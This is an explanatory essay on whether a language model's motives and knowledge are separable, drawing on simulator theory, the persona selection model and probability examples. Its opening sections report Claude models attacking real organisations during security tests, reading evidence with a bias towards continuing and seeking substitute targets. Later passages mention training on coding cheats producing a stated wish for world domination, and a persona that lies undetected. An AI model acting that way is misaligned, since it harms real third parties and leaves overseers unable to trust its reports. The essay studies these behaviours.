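# Whether motive and knowledge are separable properties of a language model

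## What it means to separate a model's motives from its knowledge

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When a model fails to do something, or does something its developers did not want, people tend to say either that it did not know enough or that it was not inclined to do better. Courts, teachers and employers rely on this distinction when they judge people. It is less clear that the two explanations refer to different things in a language model, because a single kind of calculation produces everything the model does.

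Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when four of its Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Each test asked the model to find a hidden piece of information in a practice break-in. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a factual mistake, saying the models had taken real targets for simulated ones. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* withdrew that explanation. It said the models had read the evidence with a bias towards carrying on, and that Anthropic should not have inferred what they believed from what they wrote.

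In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated in the reasoning it wrote before each action. To test whether this mattered, the researchers returned to points in the record, changed the evidence the model saw, and had it continue many times from each point. At one point, signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet and not a replica stopped the model from using its planned route, but in 22% of continuations it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

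The model may have misjudged the facts or discounted them. Anthropic's comparison of the model with fresh copies of itself suggests discounting. The copies saw each piece of evidence alone and took 79% of it as a sign of a real system, so the model was able to recognise one. During the incident, it clearly read the evidence that way in 1% of its actions. The gap probably overstates the bias, since the copies had not read the instructions describing a simulation and had less reason to expect one. The model also mostly stopped once the evidence left no room for doubt, which suggests an honest mistake.

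Two of the other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that its target was a real company. It acted against the target in about 69% of continuations without further proof of this and 67% with it. Permission had a much larger effect. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered the rate to about 23%, and a note from the operator lowered it to zero. An internal research model stopped in every continuation when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, compared with 5.5% when they changed nothing.

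A separate incident took place in July 2026 at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic replayed the same incident with warnings at different moments. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a warning about real harm before the attack began cut the rate at which the model started it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, evidence of real people raised the rate at which the model gave up only from 2% to 5%. These figures don't fit well with the model merely lacking a fact, since the late evidence should then have helped more, or with it simply not caring about harm, since the early warning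 should then have helped less.

### From predicted text to an assistant

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

These probabilities are the model's conditional distribution, and the text to the right of the bar is its context. The context includes the user's question, any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt) and whatever the model has written so far. Software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. An agent works the same way, except that some of the text it writes is commands. A program around the model carries out these commands and adds the results to the context.

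Developers arrive at the probabilities by training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the first stage, pre-training, they start with a network whose numerical parameters are random and feed it an enormous collection of text. They adjust the parameters step by step so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody marks which parts of the text are facts. The network learns grammar, facts about the world and the habits of many kinds of writer together, because all of these help it predict the next token. The result is a base model, which may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, as in a printed quiz.

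Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also have people or another model compare its answers, then adjust its parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can provide the reward used in training. After post-training, the model writes the lines of one particular character, the Assistant, in dialogue with users.

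Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of text) changes the same kind of parameters whatever its purpose. Van Duijn and colleagues list among its uses giving a customer-service bot its tone of voice and teaching a model the terms and logic of a specialist field. The first looks like a change of disposition and the second like a change of knowledge, but nothing in the procedure requires the network to store them in different places.

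### Capability, propensity, knowledge and motive

Capability and propensity both describe behaviour. A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, such as with clear instructions and several attempts. A propensity is what it tends to do under ordinary conditions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain age or gender. It can find the best allocation when age and gender play no part, but its bias makes the allocation worse when they do. In the paper's formal account, more capability never makes success less likely, whereas a propensity can do harm by being too strong or too weak, as when a decision-maker is too averse to risk or not averse enough.

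Knowledge and motive both help explain a model's behaviour. Knowledge is information about the world that the model can draw on, whether or not it states it. A motive is a state that explains the model's tendency to act in a certain way by what the model favours, and it should also steer behaviour in new situations. Suppose a man drives the same road every evening. If the road closes and he finds another route, he was trying to get home, whereas waiting at the barrier would make the drive look more like a habit.

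When researchers showed Anthropic's research model only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it left the real targets alone in every continuation. It then always began searching for simulated targets that might count instead. Its information had changed, but its aim of finishing the task apparently had not. That aim had limits, though, because when the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of finding its original target gone.

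When Mythos 5 was reminded that only the named systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest thing in the context. It stopped 40% of the time if three of its own turns came after the reminder, even though the reminder was still in the context. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been following it. It is doubtful that this counts as a motive, since it is hard to say what the model would be favouring.

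Linguists and psychologists have long used a related distinction between competence and performance. As Noam Chomsky defined them in 1965, competence is the underlying capacity and performance is how it is used on a particular occasion. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. A base model may likewise be unable to answer in a test's required format but still give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The distinction is not equivalent to the one between knowledge and motive, because performance can fail, as the child's does, for reasons unrelated to willingness.

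The same caution applies to the "knowing-doing gap", the tendency of models to say one thing in text and do another as agents. Van Duijn and colleagues consider three explanations for why a model might state what another agent believes but not act accordingly: the capacity is missing, it is present but needs prompting, or the network contains the relevant information but doesn't connect it to the choice of action. None of these involves a motive. A model that says an attack would harm people and then attacks shows this kind of gap, and a bad motive is only one possible explanation.

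### Three senses of "separable"

Motive and knowledge are separable in prediction if treating them as two variables predicts behaviour better than treating them as one. For example, an insurer who knows both how well someone drives and how much they enjoy speed will forecast accidents better than one who has only a single score for "driver quality". Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly report that measurements of capability and propensity together predicted models' behaviour better than either did alone. However, capability and propensity are not quite the same as knowledge and motive, so it takes further argument to extend this result to them.

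Motive and knowledge are separable by intervention if someone can change one without changing the other. For example, a new road sign can tell drivers about a lower speed limit without changing their wish to be home by six. Editing the evidence shown to Mythos 5 was an attempt to do this, and it changed the model's words far more than its actions. This shows a difference between its words and actions, but it separates knowledge from motive only if the model's words reflected what it knew, an assumption Anthropic had just given up.

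A model's motives and knowledge are separately represented if they correspond to different states or mechanisms in the network, just as an old car radio has one circuit for the station and another for the volume.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. In a bath with a hot tap and a cold tap, water temperature and flow rate are separable in prediction and by intervention but don't have separate mechanisms. Predicting how the bath will turn out requires knowing both, and one can make the water warmer at the same flow by opening the hot tap a little and closing the cold one to match. But no tap or pipe controls only the temperature. Separate mechanisms don't guarantee the other two kinds of separability either. Suppose a firm keeps job grades and salaries in separate files, with a strict rule that fixes each salary by grade. Under that rule, nobody can change a grade and leave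 the salary alone, and anyone who knows the grade learns nothing more from the salary.

Evidence for one sense therefore does not automatically carry over to the others. Behavioural tests can settle questions of prediction. To find out what a network represents, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity. But van Duijn and colleagues warn that a network may not use information that a probe can read, so researchers also have to alter the activity and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic examined Mythos 5 with a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the surroundings simulated, the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the finding as weak evidence.

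### What it would mean for post-training to suppress a behaviour

People often claim that post-training only suppresses what the base model would otherwise do. This can mean that the ability remains, so that the right prompt or a little more training would bring the behaviour back. Experiments on recovered abilities bear on this reading. The claim can also mean that the inclination remains, so that the model still favours the behaviour and will produce it in situations the training didn't cover. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop writing insults. If only the ability remains, the main worry is users who try to extract insults, and a filter on requests would prevent much of this. If the inclination remains, the model may write insults unasked in some kinds of conversation that the training didn't include.

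Saying that a model still has the ability to insult differs from saying that it still has the inclination only if someone can tell the two apart. Otherwise, both claims mean that insults are still probable in some contexts, and people can disagree only about how ordinary or contrived those contexts are.

Anthropic's tests of a later model show how hard this can be. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. In every harmful run the model had reasoned that the situation was fake in some way, so the rate of harm is the product of two factors:

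$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{judges it fake}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{judges it fake})$$

Anthropic reports that both factors were lower in the newer model. The drop in the second can be read as a better motive, but the drop in the first is not clearly better knowledge. If Mythos 5 leaned towards whatever conclusion let it continue, as Anthropic thinks it did in the original incident, then its motive also affected the first factor. And because these surroundings really were simulated, a model that judged them fake less often was wrong more often.

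How one interprets such results depends on what one thinks a language model is. On one view, a model is only a conditional distribution, and "motive" and "knowledge" are two ways of describing it. On a second view, motives belong to a character that the network simulates, such as the Assistant, while the wider store of knowledge belongs to the network itself. The persona selection model is a recent version of this view. On a third view, the network has its own beliefs and goals, which may differ from those of any character it simulates.

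## The view that there is only a conditional distribution

If a language model is only a conditional distribution, then "it can't" and "it isn't inclined to" are both remarks about the probabilities it gives to tokens in different contexts. Someone who had a list of these probabilities for every possible context could work out how often the model would write any text in each one. Learning that the model had a certain motive would not improve their predictions, since the list would already cover every case in which the motive could make a difference.

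### A predictor without aims

This view owes much of its appeal to "Simulators", an essay published in September 2022 by a writer known as Janus. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explained a few months later, early writers on AI safety had expected AI systems to pursue goals, obey orders or answer questions. The GPT models of the time did none of these reliably, and could fail even when told directly to write a poem about trees. Janus proposed that they were simulators, which continue a text according to the patterns of language, much as a physical situation develops according to the laws of physics. Calling physics an agent whose goal is to make things happen lawfully would add nothing to those laws.

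Pre-training gives this view some support, since it trains the network to predict text by honest, mistaken and lying writers alike. The network's predictions also don't affect the text it receives next, so at this stage it can't reduce its errors by steering events towards some outcome. Jacob Andreas proposed in the same year that models represent the aims of the writers they imitate, but the view discussed here requires only that the predictor has no aims of its own.

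Janus's essay describes a user who got a poor answer from a model, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. It seems wrong to call the model unable to answer well the first time, since it did so a moment later. It is also odd to call it unwilling, because the new wording gave it no reason to be more cooperative. On Janus's account, the model was continuing a different text the second time, and a good answer was a more likely continuation of that text than of the first.

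The argument from pre-training is weaker for assistants, because developers reward them for results. A defender of the view can reply that post-training only replaces one set of probabilities with another. On this account, describing the new model as pursuing a reward is a way of saying how its probabilities differ from those of a reference model.

### One table, two summaries

A table with invented numbers makes the claim more precise. Suppose users put the same hard question to a model in three ways.

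| Context | Chance of a correct answer | Share of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.02 | 90% |
| Question framed as one for an expert | 0.90 | 2% |
| Question framed as one for a child | 0.05 | 8% |

The model's inclination to answer correctly is an average over ordinary contexts, weighted by how often each comes up. Its ability is the highest value among the contexts that count as allowed:

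$$\text{inclination} = 0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.05 = 0.04$$

$$\text{ability} = \max(0.02,\ 0.90,\ 0.05) = 0.90$$

The model tends to get the question wrong, but it can also get it right. Both statements describe the same probability distribution over its answers.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), a paper on making models unlearn particular characters, uses much the same scheme. It writes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ for the probability of a response $y$ to a question $x$ under a system prompt $c$, and scores how strongly each response expresses a given persona. The average score is a single function of the context, and it may be low under the default prompt and high under a prompt that asks for the persona.

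The line between "does not" and "can" also blurs with repetition. If each attempt has a 0.02 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{200} \approx 0.98$$

Thirty-five attempts give a better than even chance of getting the right answer at least once. A user who asks once would say that the model doesn't answer the question, but a company that can pay for 200 attempts and can recognise the right answer would say that it does.

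However, success over many attempts is not enough to show knowledge. If the question has fifty possible answers, a model that picks one at random also succeeds 2% of the time and has the same 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The expert framing distinguishes the two models because it would leave the random guesser at 2%. But this difference is also in the table, so a defender of the view can describe it without a separate notion of knowledge.

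Offering a person a reward is one way to tell whether they are unable or just unwilling to do something. For a model, the offer is just more text in the context, so it only produces another context with its own distribution over outputs. Defining ability as what a model would succeed at if it tried has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which contexts count as making it try.

Current assistants respond to framing less neatly than the invented model does. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told six models to take reading tests as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly". The models still got between 96% and 99% right, compared with 69% for pupils in grades 4 to 6. The instruction barely restrained the models, but limiting how much of the text they could draw on brought their scores closer to those of the pupils.

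A faithful simulator of a ten-year-old should make a ten-year-old's mistakes, so this result counts against describing today's assistants as simulators of whomever the prompt names. It counts less against the claim that there is only a distribution. The models may be unable to imitate ignorance, or post-training may have strongly inclined them to give right answers. A proponent of the claim would say that both explanations describe a model that stayed accurate under the framing tried, and that they differ only in what they predict for other framings.

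### Conditioning on an outcome and wanting it

When a prompt describes a successful expert and the model then succeeds, it is tempting to say that the model was trying to succeed. The essay *Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents* shows why this doesn't follow. Imagine a predictor trained on the records of 1,000 agents who each tried to turn \$1,000 into \$10,000. Five invested carefully and all succeeded. The other 995 bought lottery tickets, and 45 of them won. Of the 50 who made the money, 90% had therefore bought tickets:

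$$P(\text{tickets} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{45}{50} = 0.90 \qquad P(\text{success} \mid \text{tickets}) = \frac{45}{995} \approx 0.045$$

If the predictor continues the story of an agent who made \$10,000, it will usually write about lottery tickets, which is the correct prediction. An agent who wanted the money would instead compare each action's chance of success, which is 100% for investing. By Bayes' theorem, this chance is proportional to how common the action is among successful agents divided by how common it is among all agents. That ratio is about 0.9 for tickets and 20 for investing.

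The essay applies this correction to GPT-2, a small base model, which was instructed to write out the alphabet but skip a particular letter. The model's ordinary output did this correctly for none of 24 letters. The corrected method compared the probability of each next token with and without the instruction. From the five tokens most likely without it, the method chose the one whose score the instruction raised most, which was correct for 8 of the 24 letters. The limit of five was a rough fix, needed because the tokens with the largest gains were otherwise mostly junk. The model's probabilities contained information about the task that its ordinary output didn't reveal, and arithmetic on two contexts recovered some of it, but the aim of getting the letter right came from the person who chose the arithmetic.

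Predicting what successful agents did differs from choosing what leads to success, and more data does not remove the difference. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which one option always yields a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes yields 1 but averages −2.5. In the example's data, a third of the runs that earned 1 had taken the gamble. A model that imitates those runs will gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, however many runs it learns from. In the paper's experiment, a model of this kind, instructed to obtain the highest reward, scored −0.02, while a method that estimated the value of each action scored 1.0, the maximum.

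These cases are consistent with the view that there is only a conditional distribution. An agent that wanted the reward would give the safe option a probability near 1, unlike a predictor of lucky winners, so the difference would still appear in the distribution. The cases do suggest being careful about inferring a model's ability from its answers under a particular framing. An expert framing produces what texts by experts usually contain, which may be worse than the best answer the model's probabilities could support.

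A predictor may also persist in a course of action without any aim of finishing it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is unsure who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is part of the context, the model becomes more confident that Maxwell wrote the paper, because writers in its training texts usually had grounds for naming an author. Something similar might explain why Mythos 5 stopped less often once it had taken several turns since a reminder of its limits. An agent who has taken three steps towards a target usually had a reason to, and would usually take a fourth. This explanation is only a conjecture.

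### Broersen's disconnect between knowledge and behaviour

*The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (Broersen, 2025) also starts from next-token prediction but reaches a different conclusion. Broersen accepts that chatbots have knowledge, in the practical sense in which a book contains knowledge, and takes their statements as evidence of it. But Broersen argues that chatbots never base their behaviour in conversation on the knowledge they state. For example, a chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. One chatbot agreed that it should comply with users' special requests, but still responded when Broersen asked it to stop responding.

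Such slips could result from too little training, so Broersen adds a thought experiment. Imagine many chess books that give the wrong rules but record only legal games. A model trained on them would learn to state the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in its training would expose the conflict. In real chess books, the rules and the games agree because the writers' knowledge guided their play. Broersen concludes that a chatbot's statements and behaviour agree only because both derive from the people who wrote its training texts. More training can make the agreement closer but can't create a causal link between the two. Rewarding good conduct may even make the disconnect worse, since the conduct then comes from the judgement of human raters while the model's statements about ethics still come from its training texts.

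Broersen's argument differs from the view that there is only a conditional distribution, because it treats knowledge and behaviour as two things with nothing connecting them. If the argument is right, changing the rules printed in the chess books would change what the model reports but not how it plays, so knowledge and behaviour would be separable by intervention in a strong sense. Someone who believes only in the distribution would say that the model has one set of probabilities after a question about the rules and another after a record of moves, and that nothing guarantees the two will match.

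Broersen also explicitly rejects behaviourism. When someone points out that a person's actions contradict their words, the person usually revises one or the other. A chatbot apologises because developers trained it to, and may then repeat the mistake. Broersen thinks the lack of a mechanism for revision matters even if the chatbot's behaviour becomes nearly perfect, whereas on the distribution view it matters only if it changes the model's output probabilities for some input.

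The thought experiment establishes less than Broersen claims. It shows that learning to predict text permits a disconnect, but not that every network trained this way has one. In ordinary chess books the games follow the rules, so a network might predict both more efficiently by using the same stored rules. The thought experiment can't show whether networks do this, because that depends on their internal workings.

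The word "never" is also too strong for information in the context. Broersen concedes in a footnote that instructions in a prompt can influence behaviour. In Anthropic's replays, a notice forbidding access made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to act against a real company. A chatbot's earlier statements in a conversation are also part of its context, so they can affect what it writes next too.

### Which contexts count

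The definition of ability as a maximum is too broad if the maximum covers every context. A context can contain the answer and an instruction to repeat it, so any model that can copy text would count as able to answer any question.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, met this problem when trying to define memorisation. One existing definition counted a passage as memorised if some prompt made the model produce it, and so applied to any passage a user could paste into the prompt. They proposed comparing the length of the passage $y$ with that of the shortest prompt $x^*$ that produces it:

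$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

A passage counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to the prompt's is greater than 1, since the prompt is then too short to contain the passage word for word. This rules out copying, but it also admits some long outputs that the model need not have memorised, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which a very short request can produce. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such requests aside because they are concerned with creative works.

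A context can contain the whole method for a task, so excluding contexts that contain the answer is not enough. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is a single finite network that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program, and the network carries it out by writing down the intermediate steps. The same prompt works for every input to the function, so it can't be a list of answers. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a specially constructed network, and doesn't show that commercial models can do this. But if all prompts counted, this network would have every ability that any computer program has, without any training.

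Someone therefore has to decide which contexts count. One sensible rule is to fix the framing before seeing the questions. A sentence such as "answer as an expert would" can't contain the answers to ten thousand questions, so if accuracy rises across all of them, the information must have come from the network. Under this rule, ability is the best average that a single framing achieves. It is not the average of the best results found for each question separately:

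$$\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_q\,[\,p(c,q)\,] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\,[\,\max_c \; p(c,q)\,]$$

Here $p(c,q)$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $q$ under framing $c$. The difference between the two sides can be large. With a hundred framings and one attempt under each, the random guesser from the earlier example would get the right answer under at least one framing 87% of the time. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), a study of the roles that system prompts assign to models, found that the best role for a question was often peculiar to that question. Strategies for choosing a role did little, if any, better than picking one at random. Choosing the best role after seeing the results would therefore credit the model with some lucky guesses.

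Fixing the framing in advance doesn't exclude Qiu and colleagues' prompts, because they are also the same for every input. A length limit would exclude most long programs, but the right limit depends on how much of the computation the prompt should be allowed to specify.

A defender can reply that averages also involve choices. A city's average temperature depends on which hours and months one includes, and nobody concludes that the city has some further property besides its temperatures. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the choice of contexts is arbitrary, but people have a reason for their choice. They leave out a prompt that contains the answer because the information would then come from the prompt rather than from the network. The rule for choosing contexts therefore relies on the idea that a network has information of its own, which the view was supposed to make unnecessary.

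A defender of this view might instead compare two models. A framing could count as allowed if it would not help a second model trained on the same texts except those about the subject. This rule refers only to probabilities, but it requires the conditional distributions of both models, so one can no longer determine the first model's ability from its own distribution alone.

### How far the two summaries can move apart

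Inclination and ability are different quantities, even though both are calculated from the same table. A second model with a 0.04 chance of success in every row would have the same inclination as the invented model, 0.04, but an ability of 0.04 instead of 0.90. If training raised the invented model's chance of success on the plain question from 0.02 to 0.90 and changed nothing else, its inclination would rise from 0.04 to about 0.83 while its ability stayed at 0.90. The two are not completely independent, because inclination is an average over the allowed contexts and can't exceed ability, which is the maximum over them.

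*More Than Just Style* (2026) offers a loose parallel. It reports experiments that gave four small models personality traits, either by training or by prompting. Across three tests of knowledge and reasoning, training changed accuracy by less than 1.2 percentage points in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the largest drop was 2.25 points. Prompting for a personality lowered scores on one of the tests, a set of easy science questions, by about 1 to 6 points in all six conditions. Training can therefore change a model's personality with almost no effect on accuracy, while changing the context may affect both. However, the experiments compare personality with general accuracy, not the inclination to do a particular thing with the ability to do it.

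Keeping more than one summary is also useful in practice because nobody has the full table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, and tests cover a tiny fraction of them. To predict the rest, people need a short description that extends from the contexts they have tried to those they haven't. If the best description treats motive and knowledge as two variables, they are separable in prediction. A defender of the view can accept this and still maintain that both variables are shorthand for a single distribution, but the view then gives no reason to stop using the distinction.

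### What the table leaves out

A table of a network's present probabilities doesn't generally determine how further training would change the network, though in some idealised cases it does. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners opened with a heart. A predictor that imitates the winners therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would win every time after doing so.

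If the predictor is repeatedly retrained on its own winning games, the share of games that open with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove more generally that, in games of limited length, repeated retraining of this kind leads to the best possible strategy. The predictor ends up choosing as an agent that wanted to win would, and each step follows from the probabilities at the step before.

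Real networks do not store each probability separately, so a network's current table of probabilities does not determine what its table will be after further training. Two networks could have identical tables, with each giving a correct answer with probability 0.02 in two different contexts, even though one has a separate parameter for each context and the other uses a single parameter for both. If developers train each network on the first context until its probability there reaches 0.90, the probability in the second context will stay at 0.02 for the network with separate parameters but rise to 0.90 for the network with a shared one.

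A defender of this view can treat further training as another kind of context and extend the table of probabilities to cover what the network would write after any further training. The account is still stated entirely in probabilities, but the defender has given up the original claim that the model is only its present conditional distribution, since two networks with the same present distribution can now count as different. In practice, two assistants that refuse exactly the same requests today may need very different amounts of retraining before they stop refusing.

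## The view that motives belong to a simulated character

On this view, the network supplies information and skill, while the character whose lines it writes supplies the motives. The network is like a novelist who knows a lot of chemistry and can write a poisoner, a doctor who tries to save the victim, and a detective who knows no chemistry. The chemistry comes from the novelist, but the wish to kill belongs to the poisoner. Similarly, if the Assistant character refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal is evidence about the character, whereas a mistake in its chemistry is usually evidence about the network.

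This view accepts that a model's outputs come from a conditional distribution, but adds that probabilities in very different contexts should change together because they depend on the same character. Knowing a few of the character's traits should therefore help to predict responses to prompts that nobody has tried. A character such as a detective presents a difficulty, though, because characters also differ in what they know.

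### Writers behind the text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave an early and precise account of how a text predictor could come to represent characters. A writer has beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and then produces an utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}} \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D) \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I)$$

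A language model is trained on text, without direct access to the writers' beliefs and desires. But these affect the whole of a text, so inferring them from its beginning helps to predict the rest. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer them, partially and approximately, and that the resulting representations influence what the model writes next, much as a writer's own beliefs and desires would.

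To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A probe of the network's state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from its average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time.

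There is no good answer to what this network as a whole believes about a disputed proposition. Andreas concludes that such beliefs exist only for the individual agents a model represents. This doesn't match the division of labour between novelist and poisoner, since the encyclopedia's authors differ only in their beliefs. In Andreas's account, characters have both beliefs and desires. The network's own knowledge concerns which beliefs go together and what sort of writer holds them.

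In one example, GPT-3 could produce the right physics even when the character it was writing about didn't know it. Andreas gave it a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected the two to fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to fall first, then added that this was incorrect.

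Andreas also suggests how to tell a belief from a desire inside a system. A belief is a part of the system's state that carries a lot of information about what the system has observed. A desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the system does. By this standard, a state of Mythos 5 that tracked the evidence of a real internet connection would be a belief. A state that predicted whether the model went ahead, but stayed the same whatever the evidence, would be a desire. A conclusion biased towards whatever let the model continue would fit neither description well. Andreas warns that the two may be hard to disentangle in a single large neural network.

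### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* applied these ideas to assistants. According to this account, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and robots in science fiction. When the network first processes a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", it gives some weight, $P(a)$, to each persona $a$ that the Assistant might be.

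Each training episode then serves as evidence. If developers train the network to give response $y$ to input $x$, personas that would probably have given that response gain weight, and the others lose it:

$$P(a \mid x, y) \propto P(a)\, P(y \mid x, a)$$

Suppose there are only three candidate personas (the numbers here are invented). In the first episode, the Assistant answers a rude user patiently, which the personas would do with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. In the second, it tells a user that their business plan has a serious flaw, which the personas would do with probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.05.

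| Persona | Weight at the start | After the patient answer | After the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and frank | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| Curt | 0.300 | 0.086 | 0.102 |
| Flattering | 0.200 | 0.057 | 0.004 |

Neither episode involved poetry, but the flattering character is now very unlikely, so the model should be less likely to praise bad poems. According to the theory, training on one behaviour affects others through the kind of character that the behaviour suggests. Anthropic uses the theory to explain why training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to express a desire for world domination, and why this no longer happened when the training prompts asked for the cheating.

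Training leaves a posterior distribution over possible Assistants, which the context narrows further during use. If a prompt contains many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, for instance, that is strong evidence for an Assistant that complies with everything. The theory therefore allows the Assistant to differ between conversations, and the network to leave the character altogether. For example, when a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued what looked like a computer program, apparently because such a placeholder usually appears in code.

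The theory uses Bayes' theorem to describe training, but developers do not calculate with it. They adjust parameters, and the network might fit the same examples without representing any character. Anthropic's researchers consider the strict version of the theory, in which further training only reweights existing hypotheses, somewhat too strong for the evidence. The theory may also fit too many possible results. If training on insecure code had left a model well-meaning, a supporter could have explained this by pointing out that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Successful predictions would be better evidence than explanations of known results.

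No persona in the pre-training text knows the special syntax that Claude uses to operate software tools, so the model has to learn it later. The theory describes this as the network learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. A mistake may reflect a gap in the character's knowledge or in the network's. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known any better. Anthropic's researchers suspect that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the network itself doesn't know the answer.

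### Alice, Bob and the 2024 Olympics

Suppose a network has learned to simulate two people. Alice knows about events up to 2025, while Bob knows only about events up to 2020. Developers then train the network to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Anthropic's researchers describe two ways it might learn to do this. It might simulate an Alice who remembers the Olympics and lies about them, or simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone asks about the Olympics.

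| | Lying Alice | Switch to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Does the character know the results? | Yes | No |
| Does the network contain the results? | Yes | Yes |
| Is a character lying? | Yes | No |
| Could the character name the winner of the 2022 World Cup? | Yes | No |

Alice withholds the information and Bob lacks it, but the network has it in both cases. To switch to Bob at the right time, the network must also detect that a question is about the 2024 Olympics.

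The two versions give identical answers to the question the developers trained on, but could differ elsewhere. If a user asks about the 2024 Olympics and the 2022 World Cup in one message, lying Alice can answer the World Cup question, whereas Bob can answer neither. This test would fail if the network could switch from Bob back to Alice halfway through its reply. Asking for Alice by name might also recover the Olympic results from the second version but have little effect on the first, in which Alice is already speaking.

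The difference matters for detecting lies from a network's internal activity. A probe trained on characters who lie might respond to Alice but not to Bob, since Bob sincerely reports his ignorance. The network would then appear honest even though training had given it a reliable way to withhold the truth. One could look for the switch instead, but internally it might have little in common with a person's decision to deceive.

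### Whether characters can have motives

A fictional character such as Hamlet doesn't really want anything, so it may seem odd to credit characters with motives. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this problem in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding belief or desire. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) gives the example of Claude quasi-believing that animal welfare is important. Chalmers is defining terms rather than reporting a discovery about minds. The terms let people discuss, for example, whether an assistant takes itself to be writing code for Linux without first settling whether it can believe anything.

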